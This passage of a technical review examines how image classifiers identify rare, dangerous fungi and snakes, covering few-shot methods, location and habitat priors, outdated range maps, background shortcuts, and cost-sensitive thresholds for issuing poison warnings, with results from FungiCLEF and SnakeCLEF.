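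Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on long-tailed data made it misclassify many pictures it had previously classified correctly, especially in rare classes, and that most of the wrong answers were related classes. They blame training with a single label per picture, which treats a closely related class as just as wrong as an unrelated one. Their method, CUE, adds labels for the five other classes that CLIP rates as most similar to each picture, and for related classes suggested by a language model. For a deadly *Amanita*, one of those extra labels could well be the edible termite mushroom. The main label still separates the two, and errors on rare classes fell overall, but errors between one dangerous pair could still have increased.

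### Recognising a species from one to four finds

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes a contest on the very rare fungal species that Picek and colleagues had set apart from the FungiTastic dataset. Each species had one to four training observations, and each observation was a single find with one or more photographs. A large network retrained on so few observations would mostly memorise them, and the leading entries used pretrained networks to turn the photographs into features.

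A common approach builds a prototype for each species, which is the average of the features of its example photographs:

prototype(c) = (1/m) × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_m)],

where f(x) is the row of numbers that the network computes for photograph x, and m is the number of examples. The program computes the same features for a new find and picks the species whose prototype points in the most similar direction. A species with four finds has no built-in advantage over one with a single find, so the class counts do not bias the answer directly. They still affect how good the prototype is. If the only example stood in moss, moss is part of the prototype. Several finds in different places average it away.

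The contest's own baseline used BioCLIP's features in this way. Its first answer was right for 12.7 per cent of test items from species with one training observation, 23.5 per cent with two, 32.9 per cent with three and 40.3 per cent with four. Each group contains different species, and some may be easier to identify than others, but the steady rise suggests that even one more real observation helps a great deal.

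The winning entry had the right species among its five best guesses 78.9 per cent of the time (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 26.7 per cent for the baseline. In *Few-Shot Fungi Classification with Prototypical Networks Using Multiple Pretrained Embedding Models*, Etheredge (2025) joined the features of four pretrained networks end to end. He made ten altered copies of every photograph by cropping, flipping and rotating it, and trained a small network to reshape the features so that species lay further apart. He then averaged the results of five such systems.

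Etheredge then removed parts of a single system to see what each contributed. The whole system scored 63.5 per cent on a validation set. (The final entry scored higher in the contest, probably in part because it also used the validation photographs as examples.) Accuracy fell to 54.6 per cent without the reshaping network and to 36.4 per cent without the altered copies. Adding a single quarter-turn copy of each photograph recovered nearly all of that second loss. Rotating a photograph cannot reveal a hidden cup, so the gain must come from better use of what the photographs already showed.

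The organisers chose top-5 accuracy because it suits an expert who wants a shortlist, but it does not measure safety. If a program shown a deadly *Amanita* lists the edible termite mushroom first, three other edible species next and the *Amanita* fifth, the result counts as a success, even though a user who reads only the first name could eat the mushroom. Like balanced error, top-5 accuracy also ignores how harmful each mistake is. A program could use the shortlist safely by warning whenever a poisonous species appears on it, but top-5 accuracy doesn't measure how many poisonous mushrooms would still be missed or how many false alarms the warnings would cause. The organisers could have calculated both, because the dataset records whether each find is toxic. The previous year's contest did put weight on confusing poisonous species with edible ones.

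One team also tested chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6 per cent and GPT-4.1 Mini 6.2 per cent, well below the 45.4 per cent the team got with a classifier built on image features. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would perform.

### New sources of information

Developers can look for more examples of a rare class in the model's pretraining data. Parashar and colleagues do this with a method called REAL. For each class, REAL searches LAION's captions for all of the class's common names and keeps the 500 pictures whose captions match best. It then trains a new last layer on this balanced set and adds the result to CLIP's usual comparison with class names. Training takes about two minutes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

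On ImageNet, REAL raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 55.2 to 58.9 per cent, and on the rest from 64.8 to 67.8. Averaged over nine datasets, accuracy on rare classes rose from 52.5 to 56.0 per cent. But using each class's most common name, without any retrieved pictures, had raised it to 56.9. Adding the pictures therefore lowered accuracy slightly on rare classes, while raising it by almost five points on common ones. With a larger version of LAION, the pictures improved accuracy on both.

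This would be expected if retrieval mostly gives more weight to pictures the network has already trained on. REAL leaves the network's features unchanged, so the new last layer can learn to link a ring to the species' name only if CLIP already detects the ring. If CLIP does not detect it, 500 more pictures will not help. Many rare species also have fewer than 500 captioned pictures, and some of those captions give the wrong name.

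Pretraining on biological images changes the features a model learns. BioCLIP was trained on about 10 million pictures of living things, with captions that can include the full chain of scientific names from kingdom to species. Its 2025 successor, BioCLIP 2, used more than 200 million. The names help with rare species because related species share part of the chain. Hundreds of *Amanita* species share the genus name, and many have a ring and a cup, so the model can learn what those look like even if it has seen the deadly species only a few times. The names also help the model separate *Amanita* from termite mushrooms, which belong to a different family, but they help less in separating a deadly *Amanita* from an edible one, since both share the genus name.

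The evidence from FungiCLEF is favourable but mixed. Janouskova and colleagues report that one team scored 61.1 per cent with BioCLIP's features and 53.5 with those of SigLIP, a general image-text model. Yet the two best entries did not use BioCLIP. In Etheredge's tests, a version of DINOv2, which learns from general pictures without captions, scored 59.8 per cent alone, and a network trained on FungiTastic's fungi scored 58.4. Combining them with a smaller DINOv2 gave 63.6, so each seems to detect something that the others miss.

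Synthetic pictures add information only if the image generator has learned more about the species than the classifier has. Parashar and colleagues prompted two generators to draw a thorn apple, a poisonous plant with white trumpet-shaped flowers. DALL-E 3 put thorns on the flower, and SD-XL drew an apple covered in thorns. Both drew the plant correctly when the prompt used its other common name, datura, so they had learned its appearance, but mainly under that name. Someone who knows the species therefore needs to check the distinguishing features in generated pictures, and for a very rare mushroom that may take as much work as finding real pictures.

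The most direct remedy is to collect matched photographs of the dangerous species and its lookalike. Experts would photograph both from the same angles, in similar light and on similar ground, with the ring and base visible, and confirm each identification by DNA or under a microscope where necessary. If the two sets differ only in the ring, the cup and the root, the model cannot reduce its training error by learning about moss or camera angle. Training then favours the features that distinguish the two species, although a large network could still memorise a small set of photographs.

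None of these studies tried this, so the argument for it relies on how training works and on the gains from additional finds in FungiCLEF. It would be expensive for all 2,427 species in the contest, but a developer would need it only for the known dangerous pairs. The collection should also include the poor photographs that users actually take, labelled by someone who examined the whole mushroom. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise a visible cup without being trained on pictures in which soil hides it.

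## Location, season and habitat as evidence

A mushroom picker often knows things a photograph doesn't show, such as the month, the region and the trees nearby. A program can use this information through a context prior, which is a prior that depends on such circumstances. In the running example, the woodland has 1 deadly mushroom for every 10 edible ones, and the corrected odds that the blurred photograph shows the deadly species are 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. The photograph is a close-up with no leaves in it, so it doesn't show which trees were nearby. If the user reports that the mushroom grew under oaks, and the ratio of deadly to edible mushrooms is five times as high there as in the woodland overall, the odds rise to 10 to 1 and the probability to 91 per cent.

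The calculation is Bayes' rule with two pieces of evidence, the photograph x and the context c:

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(x, c | y) × P(y).

(The sign ∝ means that the two sides stay in proportion from one class y to the next.) Now assume that image and context are independent given the class. For mushrooms, this means that photographs of one species taken under oaks look like photographs of the same species taken anywhere else. P(x, c | y) then splits into P(x | y) × P(c | y). By Bayes' rule again, the first factor is proportional to P(y | x) / P(y) and the second to P(y | c) / P(y). Substituting both gives

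P(y | x, c) ∝ P(y | x) × P(y | c) / P(y).

The program multiplies the classifier's posterior for each class by that class's probability in the context, divides by the class's overall prior, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the label-shift formula with the class frequencies under the oaks as the new prior.

The P(y) in the denominator must be the prior built into the classifier. The model in the example trained on 1 deadly mushroom for every 200 edible ones and gave odds of 0.1 that this mushroom was deadly. Under the oaks there is 1 deadly mushroom for every 2 edible ones, so the corrected odds are 0.1 × (1/2) ÷ (1/200) = 10, as before. Without the division they would be 0.05, a probability of 5 per cent, because the result would still include the training imbalance. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*,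 drop the division by assuming that all classes are equally common overall. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2021), in *Danish Fungi 2020*, keep it, which is safer for long-tailed data.

### When the photograph already shows the habitat

The independence assumption fails if the classifier has already used the habitat visible in the picture. Suppose the photograph's likelihood ratio of 20 combines a factor of 4 from the mushroom itself and a factor of 5 from oak leaves around the stem. The odds of 2 already account for the oak leaves. If the user also selects "oak wood" from a menu, the program multiplies the odds by 5 again and reports a probability of 91 per cent, when the correct figure is still 67 per cent.

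That mistake errs on the side of caution, but the opposite one understates the danger. A mushroom might look 20 times more like the deadly species but lie among pine needles, which favour the edible species fivefold. The correct odds that it is deadly are 20 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.4, or a probability of 29 per cent. Counting the pines twice gives odds of 0.08, or 7 per cent.

Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that a picture's background may reveal its location, but proceed as if it did not. Picek and colleagues concede that the season and the substrate (the material a fungus grows on, such as bark or soil) change the look of the mushroom as well as its background. They defend the rule as practical because a classifier trained without context has no information about how a species' appearance varies with context, and because the rule works on a finished model that nobody can retrain. However,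 a user of a text-only chat service can only mention the country in the question, which may not help.

Two facts about the context can also overlap. To combine habitat and month, Picek and colleagues multiply the two context probabilities and divide once more by the overall prior, which assumes that the facts are independent. Counting how often each species turns up in each habitat in each month avoids this assumption, but 30 records of a species are too few to fill such a table. A third option is to train one network on pictures and context together, as *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* did. Such a network can learn that leaves in the picture and "oak wood" on the form are the same evidence, but it can also memorise the two or three places where someone happened to photograph a rare species.

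### Learning where species live from sightings

The rule requires P(y | c), which for location is the probability of each species at any point on the map. Confirming that a species is absent from a place takes a skilled and exhaustive search, so nearly all the available data are presence-only, meaning they record where a species was seen but not where it was absent.

Mac Aodha and colleagues trained a small network on such sightings. Given a longitude, latitude and date, it scores every species between 0 and 1. For each sighting, training raises the score of the reported species at that place and lowers the scores of all the others there. It also lowers every species' score at a random place and time. In effect, this training method assumes a species is absent wherever nobody has reported it, though the network fills in gaps between nearby sightings. The researchers call this a very strong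 assumption, and chose it because it lets the prior strongly suppress the image classifier's wrong guesses.

They tested the method on iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wildlife and identify one another's finds. Adding the prior raised accuracy from 63.3 to 69.6 per cent on the 2017 collection and from 60.2 to 72.7 per cent on the 2018 collection. Almost all of this gain came from location, since leaving out the date lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The prior helped a stronger image classifier nearly as much, raising its accuracy from 66.2 to 77.5 per cent, so the stronger classifier and the prior seem to correct different mistakes. On a collection of everyday things such as bands and iPods, which people photograph everywhere, the prior added about half a point.

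Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to 47,375 species and 35.5 million sightings in *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*. Their better range models raised an image classifier's accuracy by about 5 to 7 points. A version trained on at most 10 sightings of each species still raised it by 4.3 points. This is encouraging for rare species, although the dataset excluded every species with fewer than 50 sightings.

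A bad range model can be worse than none. Cole and colleagues also tried dividing the globe into cells and ruling out any species with no reports from the cell where the picture was taken. With large cells, this raised accuracy by up to 4.1 points. With the smallest cells they tried, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, presumably because many species lived in cells where no one had yet reported them. Some simpler statistical models lowered accuracy by up to 5.6 points.

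These gains also come from favourable conditions. The test photographs were posted by the same community that supplied the sightings, so the prior had the most data for the places where most of the pictures were taken. Both groups found that their data lean heavily towards North America, Europe and New Zealand, so such a map would probably be less useful to a forager in rural Guizhou.

### What context added for fungi and snakes

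Danish Fungi 2020 holds 295,938 images of 1,604 species, and nearly all of them come with a date, one of 32 habitats and one of 32 substrates. Picek and colleagues estimated each context prior by counting. For the month, they took the share of each species among the training records from that month. Boletes, for instance, almost never appear in January. Their best model gave these results:

| Context added | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
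|---|---|---|
| None | 80.45 | – |
| Month | 81.40 | 0.95 |
| Substrate | 81.58 | 1.13 |
| Habitat | 81.95 | 1.50 |
| All three | 83.40 | 2.95 |

The accuracy gains from adding each of the three kinds of context separately sum to 3.58 points, more than the 2.95 gained from adding them together, so the information they provide partly overlaps. A weaker image model gained more, 3.81 points. Macro F1, which weights every species equally, rose from 0.743 to 0.796. This was a larger rise than in accuracy, so the benefit was not limited to common species.

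These results do not show that the program missed fewer poisonous mushrooms, because they do not separate poisonous species from the rest. Setting a rare species' prior from counts is also risky. A species with 31 images has about 28 in the training set, spread over 32 possible habitats, so many of its habitat counts will be zero. Unless the developer adjusts those zeros, the rule gives the species zero probability in every habitat where it has no record. For the later FungiTastic collection, Picek and colleagues give the date, habitat, substrate, location and toxicity of each find. A researcher could use it to settle whether context reduces missed poisonous mushrooms by comparing recall for those species with and without context.

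Even a coarse location helps a great deal in identifying snakes. In *Deep Learning for Snake Species Identification to Support Snakebite Treatment*, Theera-Ampornpunt, Treepong and Buaphet (2026) trained six image models on 1,599 species from 209 countries, with between 4 and 2,074 images of each species. They then applied a form of the rule above, using only the country. This removed more than 40 per cent of each model's errors, and the best model named the species correctly about eight times in ten. However, the models remained unreliable for medically important species with few images.

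In an earlier contest entry, *Watch out Venomous Snake Species*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that the contest's combined score rose from 89.5 to 90.9 when they added location data. They switched to sharper images at the same time, so the gain is harder to interpret.

Country information probably works so well because it rules out the thousand or more snake species that live elsewhere. It helps much less with two lookalikes that live in the same place. *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs* tested 45 mostly North American classes and lists 44 pairs of species that either the program or human experts confused more than 10 per cent of the time. Only four of those pairs have ranges that do not overlap. In the richest regions, more than 125 snake species can live within a square 50 kilometres across. Similarly, a deadly mushroom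 and its edible double that grow in the same wood can be separated only by finer context, such as the kind of tree. Location helps most when the harmless lookalike does not grow in the region at all, as when a picker has in mind an edible species from another continent.

Location can help identify species that are missing from a model's training data. *ChiroEcho* (2026), which identifies bats from their calls, tested this by leaving two species out of training. The model predicted only the genus, and location was then used to choose the species. This gave the right name for 69.5 per cent of the recordings of one species and 95.4 per cent of the other. Two species are a small test, but a mushroom program could use a similar step to go from "some kind of *Amanita*" to a list of the *Amanita* species known nearby, including deadly ones for which it has no pictures. The result would depend on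 how complete and accurate that list is.

### When the map is wrong

Suppose the app's range map predates the deadly species' arrival in the user's region, so the app cuts the odds of that species a hundredfold. For the blurred photograph, the odds fall from 2 to 0.02, and the probability from 67 to 2 per cent. The app then shows the user "edible, 98 per cent", even though the image model worked correctly.

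The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, could easily cause such an error. It causes most deaths from foraged mushrooms worldwide, according to *Amanita phalloides Mushroom Poisonings* (Vo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017). *A review on the diversity, phylogeography and population genetics of Amanita mushrooms* traces how people have spread this European species. Botanists recorded it repeatedly in North America from the nineteenth century on, and the review cites genetic work supporting the view that it came from Europe. People also carried it to Australia, New Zealand and South Africa with the trees it lives on. *Pangenomics of the death cap mushroom Amanita phalloides, and of Agaricales* (Drott, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes it as still invading California. Its ability to produce spores without a mate, reported in *Invasive Californian death caps develop mushrooms unisexually and bisexually*,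 may partly explain its success there. A map based on the native range would therefore be wrong on several continents, and a single figure for the whole United States would be too low for the Californian coast.

Abundance also changes from year to year. Vo and colleagues write that in late November 2016, members of a mycological society around San Francisco warned California's poison centre of an unusually large crop of death caps after heavy rain and warm weather. An average for November cannot predict such a crop. KQED's *Foraging for Mushrooms?* (2026) reports that wild mushrooms poisoned about 50 people in the state during the most recent complete rainy season, compared with roughly five in a usual year. Four of them died and four needed new livers. Poisonings are a poor measure of how many mushrooms grew, since they also depend on how many people go picking, but a prior based on quiet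 years would still have been badly out of date.

The date a species arrived in a region may be unknown. *Does a citizen science project describe the biogeography of exotic Aureoboletus projectellus* is about a non-native edible mushroom that Poles now gather. The first documented European record is from Lithuania in 2007, but interviewees remembered the mushroom in northern Poland from the late 1980s, which would mean it went unrecorded for about twenty years. Long-term monitoring of the region's fungi does not support those memories, and the researchers settled on 2007 as the likely start of its spread.

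Native species can also turn up in areas where they were thought to have died out. *Rare "angel of death" mushroom found growing in Soest* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a mycologist leading a tour in the Dutch province of Utrecht found *Amanita virosa*, a deadly species presumed extinct in the region. Volunteers in Denmark have also rediscovered several fungi that experts had considered extinct there, and have added more than 180 species to the national list.

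The way people collect records can preserve such gaps. When a user of the Atlas of Danish Fungi proposes a name, the website scores the proposal's reliability, partly from how common the species is and where and when it usually grows. Picek and colleagues describe this as a quality check, and it surely catches many mistakes. But a correct report of a deadly species outside its known range starts with a low score and needs more support from other users before the atlas accepts it. Experts can approve it regardless of the score, but if they don't get to it, the record is missing from the next map and the next find there scores just as low.

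### A lower limit on the hazard's prior

A developer can guard against bad maps by setting a minimum for a hazard's prior, regardless of context. In the example, the map lowers the ratio of deadly to edible mushrooms from 1 to 10 to 1 to 1,000. With a minimum of 1 to 100, the odds that the blurred photograph shows the deadly species are 20 × 1/100 = 0.2, a probability of 17 per cent instead of 2. "Edible" is still the more likely label, but an app that warns users at 10 per cent would now warn them.

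Some developers instead remove unlikely species from the list of candidates. *Tile-Based ViT Inference with Visual-Cluster Priors for Zero-Shot Multi-Species Plant Identification*, a 2025 contest entry, cut its list from 7,806 plants to 4,981. It kept a species only if the record nearest to a point in southern France was in France, Spain, Italy or Switzerland. That filter made sense for the contest because the test pictures came from the same region. In a tool for foragers, it would make a newly arrived poisonous plant impossible to identify, however clear the picture.

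The cost of a minimum is false alarms where the map is right. Assume, as before, that the same ambiguous blur affects 20 per cent of photographs of the deadly species and 1 per cent of those of the edible one, and that the app warns at 10 per cent. Users upload 10,000 edible mushrooms:

- If the true ratio is 1 to 1,000, they also upload 10 deadly ones, of which 2 are blurred. The minimum causes 100 false alarms and catches 2 deadly mushrooms that the app would otherwise have missed.
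- If the map is out of date and the true ratio is still 1 to 10, there are 1,000 deadly ones, of which 200 are blurred. The same 100 false alarms now come with 200 deadly mushrooms caught.

The right minimum depends on how likely the map is to be wrong, and a developer can include that directly in the prior. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the true ratio is 1 to 10 and a 95 per cent chance that the map's 1 to 1,000 is right, the average prior is about 1 to 180. The specimen in the blurred photograph then has a 10 per cent chance of being deadly, five times the chance if the map is trusted completely. A small doubt makes this much difference because the map's ratio is so extreme.

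Setting a minimum prior for every hazardous species soon becomes unworkable. Giving each of China's roughly 500 recorded poisonous fungi a prior of at least 0.1 per cent would use up about half of the total probability, and almost any doubtful picture would set off a warning. It seems more sensible to reserve the minimum for deadly species with a common edible lookalike, and to set it higher for those already known in neighbouring regions or spreading with planted trees.

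Some indirect evidence supports minimums. Mac Aodha and colleagues found that simpler location priors, based on the nearest known sightings, worked better after they added the same small amount to every species, which protects species with no sightings nearby. The drop in accuracy that Cole and colleagues saw with their smallest cells also suggests that ruling species out is dangerous. Both results concern overall accuracy, and neither group measured how many more hazards a minimum would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

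### Context that the model picks up by itself

An image model can also learn to use the background without being designed to. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service's top answers included "cow", with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five answers included water and seashore but no animal.

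"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured how well a classifier recognises animals against unfamiliar backgrounds. It used wildlife cameras, which stay in one spot and so have almost the same background in every picture. The researchers trained a network on pictures from 10 cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by 9 new cameras in the same region. The network mislabelled 19 per cent of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41 per cent at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so a change in class frequencies probably does not explain the gap.

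Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8 per cent at familiar cameras and 20 per cent at new ones. This is a large improvement in both places, and a mushroom app could easily crop its pictures too. But the error rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, perhaps because a crop keeps some background as well as the local lighting and the camera's usual angle. The problem remains, and *WildIng* (2026) addresses it for classifiers used across regions, using the same pictures along with others from the African savanna.

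In the snake benchmark, the program labelled 5 per cent of pictures of the rosy boa, a harmless snake, as western diamondback rattlesnakes. Both species live in the Sonoran Desert, and the researchers suspect that people photograph them against similar ground. They suggest the same explanation for the program labelling 14 per cent of gopher snakes as rosy boas, although the two look quite different. These mistakes are false alarms or mix-ups between harmless snakes, but the same reliance on background could equally lead the program to label a rattlesnake as harmless. Medical classifiers can similarly learn to recognise which hospital took a scan.

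Image-text models learn such associations from captions. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured them with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If "mushroom" and "basket" each appeared in 1 caption in 1,000, they would appear together by chance in 1 caption in a million. If they appeared together in 50 captions per million instead, the fraction would be 50 and the PMI about 3.9. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, it separates unusual pairings from words that are simply rare.

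Researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each showing a familiar object with a second object, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION's 400 million image-text pairs to name the familiar one. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two objects' names, which measures how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. The model was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5 per cent most unusual pairs than on the 5 per cent most usual. Generated pictures of odd combinations might be hard to recognise for other reasons, so the researchers also pasted small images of a second object into real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points.

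Model size made little difference to the gap on the generated pictures, which was 14.8 points for the smallest model and 13.4 for the largest. Further training on photographs with pasted objects shrank the gap to 1 point on new photographs of that kind but made little difference on the generated pictures. LLaVA, which is built on CLIP, also tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often appear together, whatever the picture showed. Today's leading chat models are far stronger than LLaVA, and it is unclear how much of this tendency remains in them.

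The study did not include poisonous mushrooms, but its findings suggest a risk in identifying them. Captions that name a deadly *Amanita* probably mention woods and warnings much more often than baskets, chopping boards or soup. A forager who photographs the day's finds on the kitchen table would then be giving the model a setting that is rare in its training data for the deadly species and common for the edible one. Developers could test this cheaply by photographing the same specimens in the wood and in the kitchen.

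One remedy is to analyse the object and its surroundings separately and then combine the results. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) tested this with three networks: one given the whole picture, one given only the object, and one given only the surroundings, with the object masked out. On ordinary test pictures, all three were right about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. On a harder test set, accuracy fell to 81.3 per cent for the whole picture, 85.9 for the object alone and 79.7 for the surroundings alone. Averaging the predictions of the object and surroundings networks, after adjusting their confidence, gave 90.4 per cent.

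A follow-up, *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), also let a network learn how to combine the two answers. This could help when the test pictures resembled the training ones, but it did not carry over well to other settings, so a fixed rule seems better for a tool that people will use in unfamiliar places. Keeping the answers separate also lets a developer limit how far the surroundings can lower a hazard's probability, as with a map.

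## Choosing a label or a warning when errors differ in harm

A program that has worked out how likely a mushroom is to be deadly still has to decide what to tell the user. Reporting the most probable label treats all errors as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard alternative, which gives every kind of error a cost and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost:

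expected cost of answer i = sum over all classes j of P(j | x) × C(i, j).

C(i, j) is the cost of giving answer i when the true class is j. If a classifier chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost, it can be right to act as if one class were true even though another is more probable. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

### The threshold for a warning

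Suppose the program can either call a mushroom edible or warn the user, and that correct answers cost nothing. If p is the probability that the mushroom is deadly, calling it edible has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Warning is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

With equal costs the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the usual rule of choosing the more probable label. If a missed hazard is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. The table applies it to the blurred photograph from the earlier sections, counting a false alarm as 1:

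| Prior used | Probability of deadly (%) | Expected cost of "edible" | Expected cost of a warning | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woodland's | 67 | 66.7 | 0.3 | Warn |
| The training counts | 9 | 9.1 | 0.9 | Warn |
| The woodland's, with a wrong range map | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Warn |
| The training counts, with a wrong range map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | "Edible" |

A low threshold therefore protects the user if only one of the mistakes occurs. The uncorrected probability of 9 per cent is high enough to trigger a warning, and so is the 2 per cent that results from the wrong map. Together, the two mistakes reduce the probability to 1 in 1,000, which is too low to trigger a warning.

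The ratio of 100 to 1 is an example, and a death is surely more than 100 times as bad as an empty basket. At 10,000 to 1, the threshold is 0.01 per cent, and all four rows get a warning. A developer who accepts a ratio like that should probably never let an app declare a mushroom safe to eat based on one photograph.

The probability in this rule is the total for all hazardous species. If a model gives an edible species 98.5 per cent and three deadly ones 0.5 per cent each, the deadly species reach the threshold only when their probabilities are added.

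Correcting for costs is separate from correcting for priors, although both shift the same score. A cost ratio of 100 has the same effect as adding log 100, or 4.6, to the deadly species' log-odds. Full logit adjustment adds 5.3 in the running example, which gives similar decisions only by coincidence, because the 5.3 is calculated from the training counts without considering harm.

A developer could build the difference in harm into training instead. Elkan proved that dividing the number or weight of harmless examples by 100 makes a learner with the usual 50 per cent threshold behave as if its threshold were 1/101. He nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and accounting for harm afterwards, because rebalancing had little effect on the standard methods of the time. Byrd and Lipton later found that the effect of class weights can fade as a neural network trains, which also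 supports this recommendation.

Gains and losses also need to be measured from the same baseline. If a developer counts a meal of edible mushrooms as a gain of 1 and missing that meal because of a false alarm as a loss of 1, the developer has counted the meal twice, and the threshold nearly doubles to 2 per cent.

A more serious difficulty is that a 1 per cent threshold works only if the classifier estimates small probabilities accurately. Elkan noted that some classifiers rank examples well but give extreme probabilities, and advised using data to choose the threshold for these classifiers. For a rare hazard, choosing a threshold this way takes more labelled examples than many developers have.

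### Costs in two identification contests

SnakeCLEF and FungiCLEF, the annual contests in identifying snakes and fungi, both introduced unequal costs in 2023. ImageCLEF's *SnakeCLEF 2023* (2023) gives the costs for snakes, and Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, give those for fungi:

| Error | SnakeCLEF cost | FungiCLEF cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless species named as another harmless one | 1 | 0 |
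| Harmless species named as a dangerous one | 2 | 1 |
| Dangerous species named as another dangerous one | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous species named as a harmless one | 5 | 100 |

When a program must choose between one harmless and one venomous snake, it scores best under the SnakeCLEF penalties by naming the venomous one only if its probability exceeds 2/7, or 29 per cent. Under the FungiCLEF penalties, the threshold for naming the poisonous species is again about 1 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of a deadly species would therefore lead to a harmless label in SnakeCLEF and a poisonous one in FungiCLEF.

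The SnakeCLEF organisers chose their penalties to illustrate that missing a venomous snake is worse than mistaking a harmless one for venomous. They do not claim that the penalties match real risks, and said that realistic ones would depend on what happens after the identification. They also assumed a single antivenom that works for every venomous bite and does no harm to a healthy person. In *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues (2023) point out that there are hundreds of antivenoms, each effective against certain species. Confusing two venomous snakes may therefore deserve a penalty well above 2. An unnecessary dose also wastes a scarce drug and can cause a severe allergic reaction or death, although they add that harm from the opposite mistake is more common.

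SnakeCLEF also combines its error rates into a percentage score, in which the rate of calling venomous snakes harmless has a weight of 5 out of 11 and macro F1, which measures how well an entry names species, has a weight of 1 out of 11. FungiCLEF's main ranking adds the average penalty from the table to the share of finds that the entry misnames.

### How winning entries cut dangerous confusions

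The best FungiCLEF entry of 2023 classified 5.3 per cent of poisonous specimens as edible. The next year's winner focused mainly on reducing these errors. *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification* (Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, 2024) describes poisonous reranking, a step applied to the trained model's output. It finds the poisonous species with the highest confidence and moves it to first place if that confidence is greater than the leading species' confidence divided by a factor α. With α = 10, an edible species leading with 60 per cent confidence loses first place if any poisonous species is above 6 per cent.

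They tried several factors on the contest's validation data:

| Reranking factor α | Finds misnamed (%) | Average cost of poisonous–edible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 41.0 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 41.3 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 0.079 |

Since each missed poisonous find adds a loss of 100, an average loss of 0.181 means at most 18 misses in 10,000 finds. At α = 10 there are at most 7. The program also misnames about 60 more finds in 10,000, because it now gives some edible mushrooms a poisonous name, but these errors are much better for a forager than missed poisonous finds.

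In theory, the contest's combined penalties imply a factor α of about 50 for a choice between one edible and one poisonous species, but results were already getting worse at 20. This is probably because the model's small probabilities were too high. Wolf and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give every wrong species some probability, so a predicted 2 per cent may correspond to a much smaller real chance. They chose 13, which worked best on the public part of the test set. This in effect follows Elkan's advice to find the threshold from data.

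They also trained the model to name the genus from the photograph. This lowered both the average confusion cost, from 0.220 to 0.181, and the share of misnamed finds, from 41.3 to 41.0 per cent. They explain that most genera are entirely edible, so learning to tell genera apart also helps the model tell many edible species from poisonous ones.

On the final test, according to their paper, the winning entry misnamed 31.1 per cent of finds at a confusion cost of 0.090. The runner-up was better at naming species, with 24.4 per cent wrong, but its confusion cost was 0.163. The third-placed team had the lowest confusion cost, 0.072, and misnamed 39.0 per cent. (Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, list a somewhat better combined score for the winner, but the same top three in the same order.)

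Hu and colleagues, who won SnakeCLEF 2023, used a blunter rule. When their model's confidence was low, they called the snake venomous if any of the model's five most probable species was venomous. Adding this rule and a location prior raised the contest score on the public test data from 91.98 to 93.65. They did not report the effect of the rule by itself, or how it changed plain accuracy.

The final results suggest that the cautious rule reduced accuracy somewhat. The winner scored 91.31 per cent with a macro F1 of 53.58, and the runner-up scored 90.19 with a macro F1 of 61.39. The organisers suspect that the rule explains why the team that was worse at naming species won, but the two entries differed in many other ways. On the Indian snakes, the winner's errors had a total penalty of 648 and the runner-up's 1,170.

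This rule applies only when the model's confidence is low, which is a weakness with common lookalikes. A snake that the model classifies as harmless with 91 per cent confidence would probably keep that label, despite a 9 per cent chance of being venomous. The rule also ignores how probable the venomous species is, so one in fifth place at 0.1 per cent changes the answer for an uncertain picture. Basing the decision on the total probability of all the venomous species would avoid both problems.

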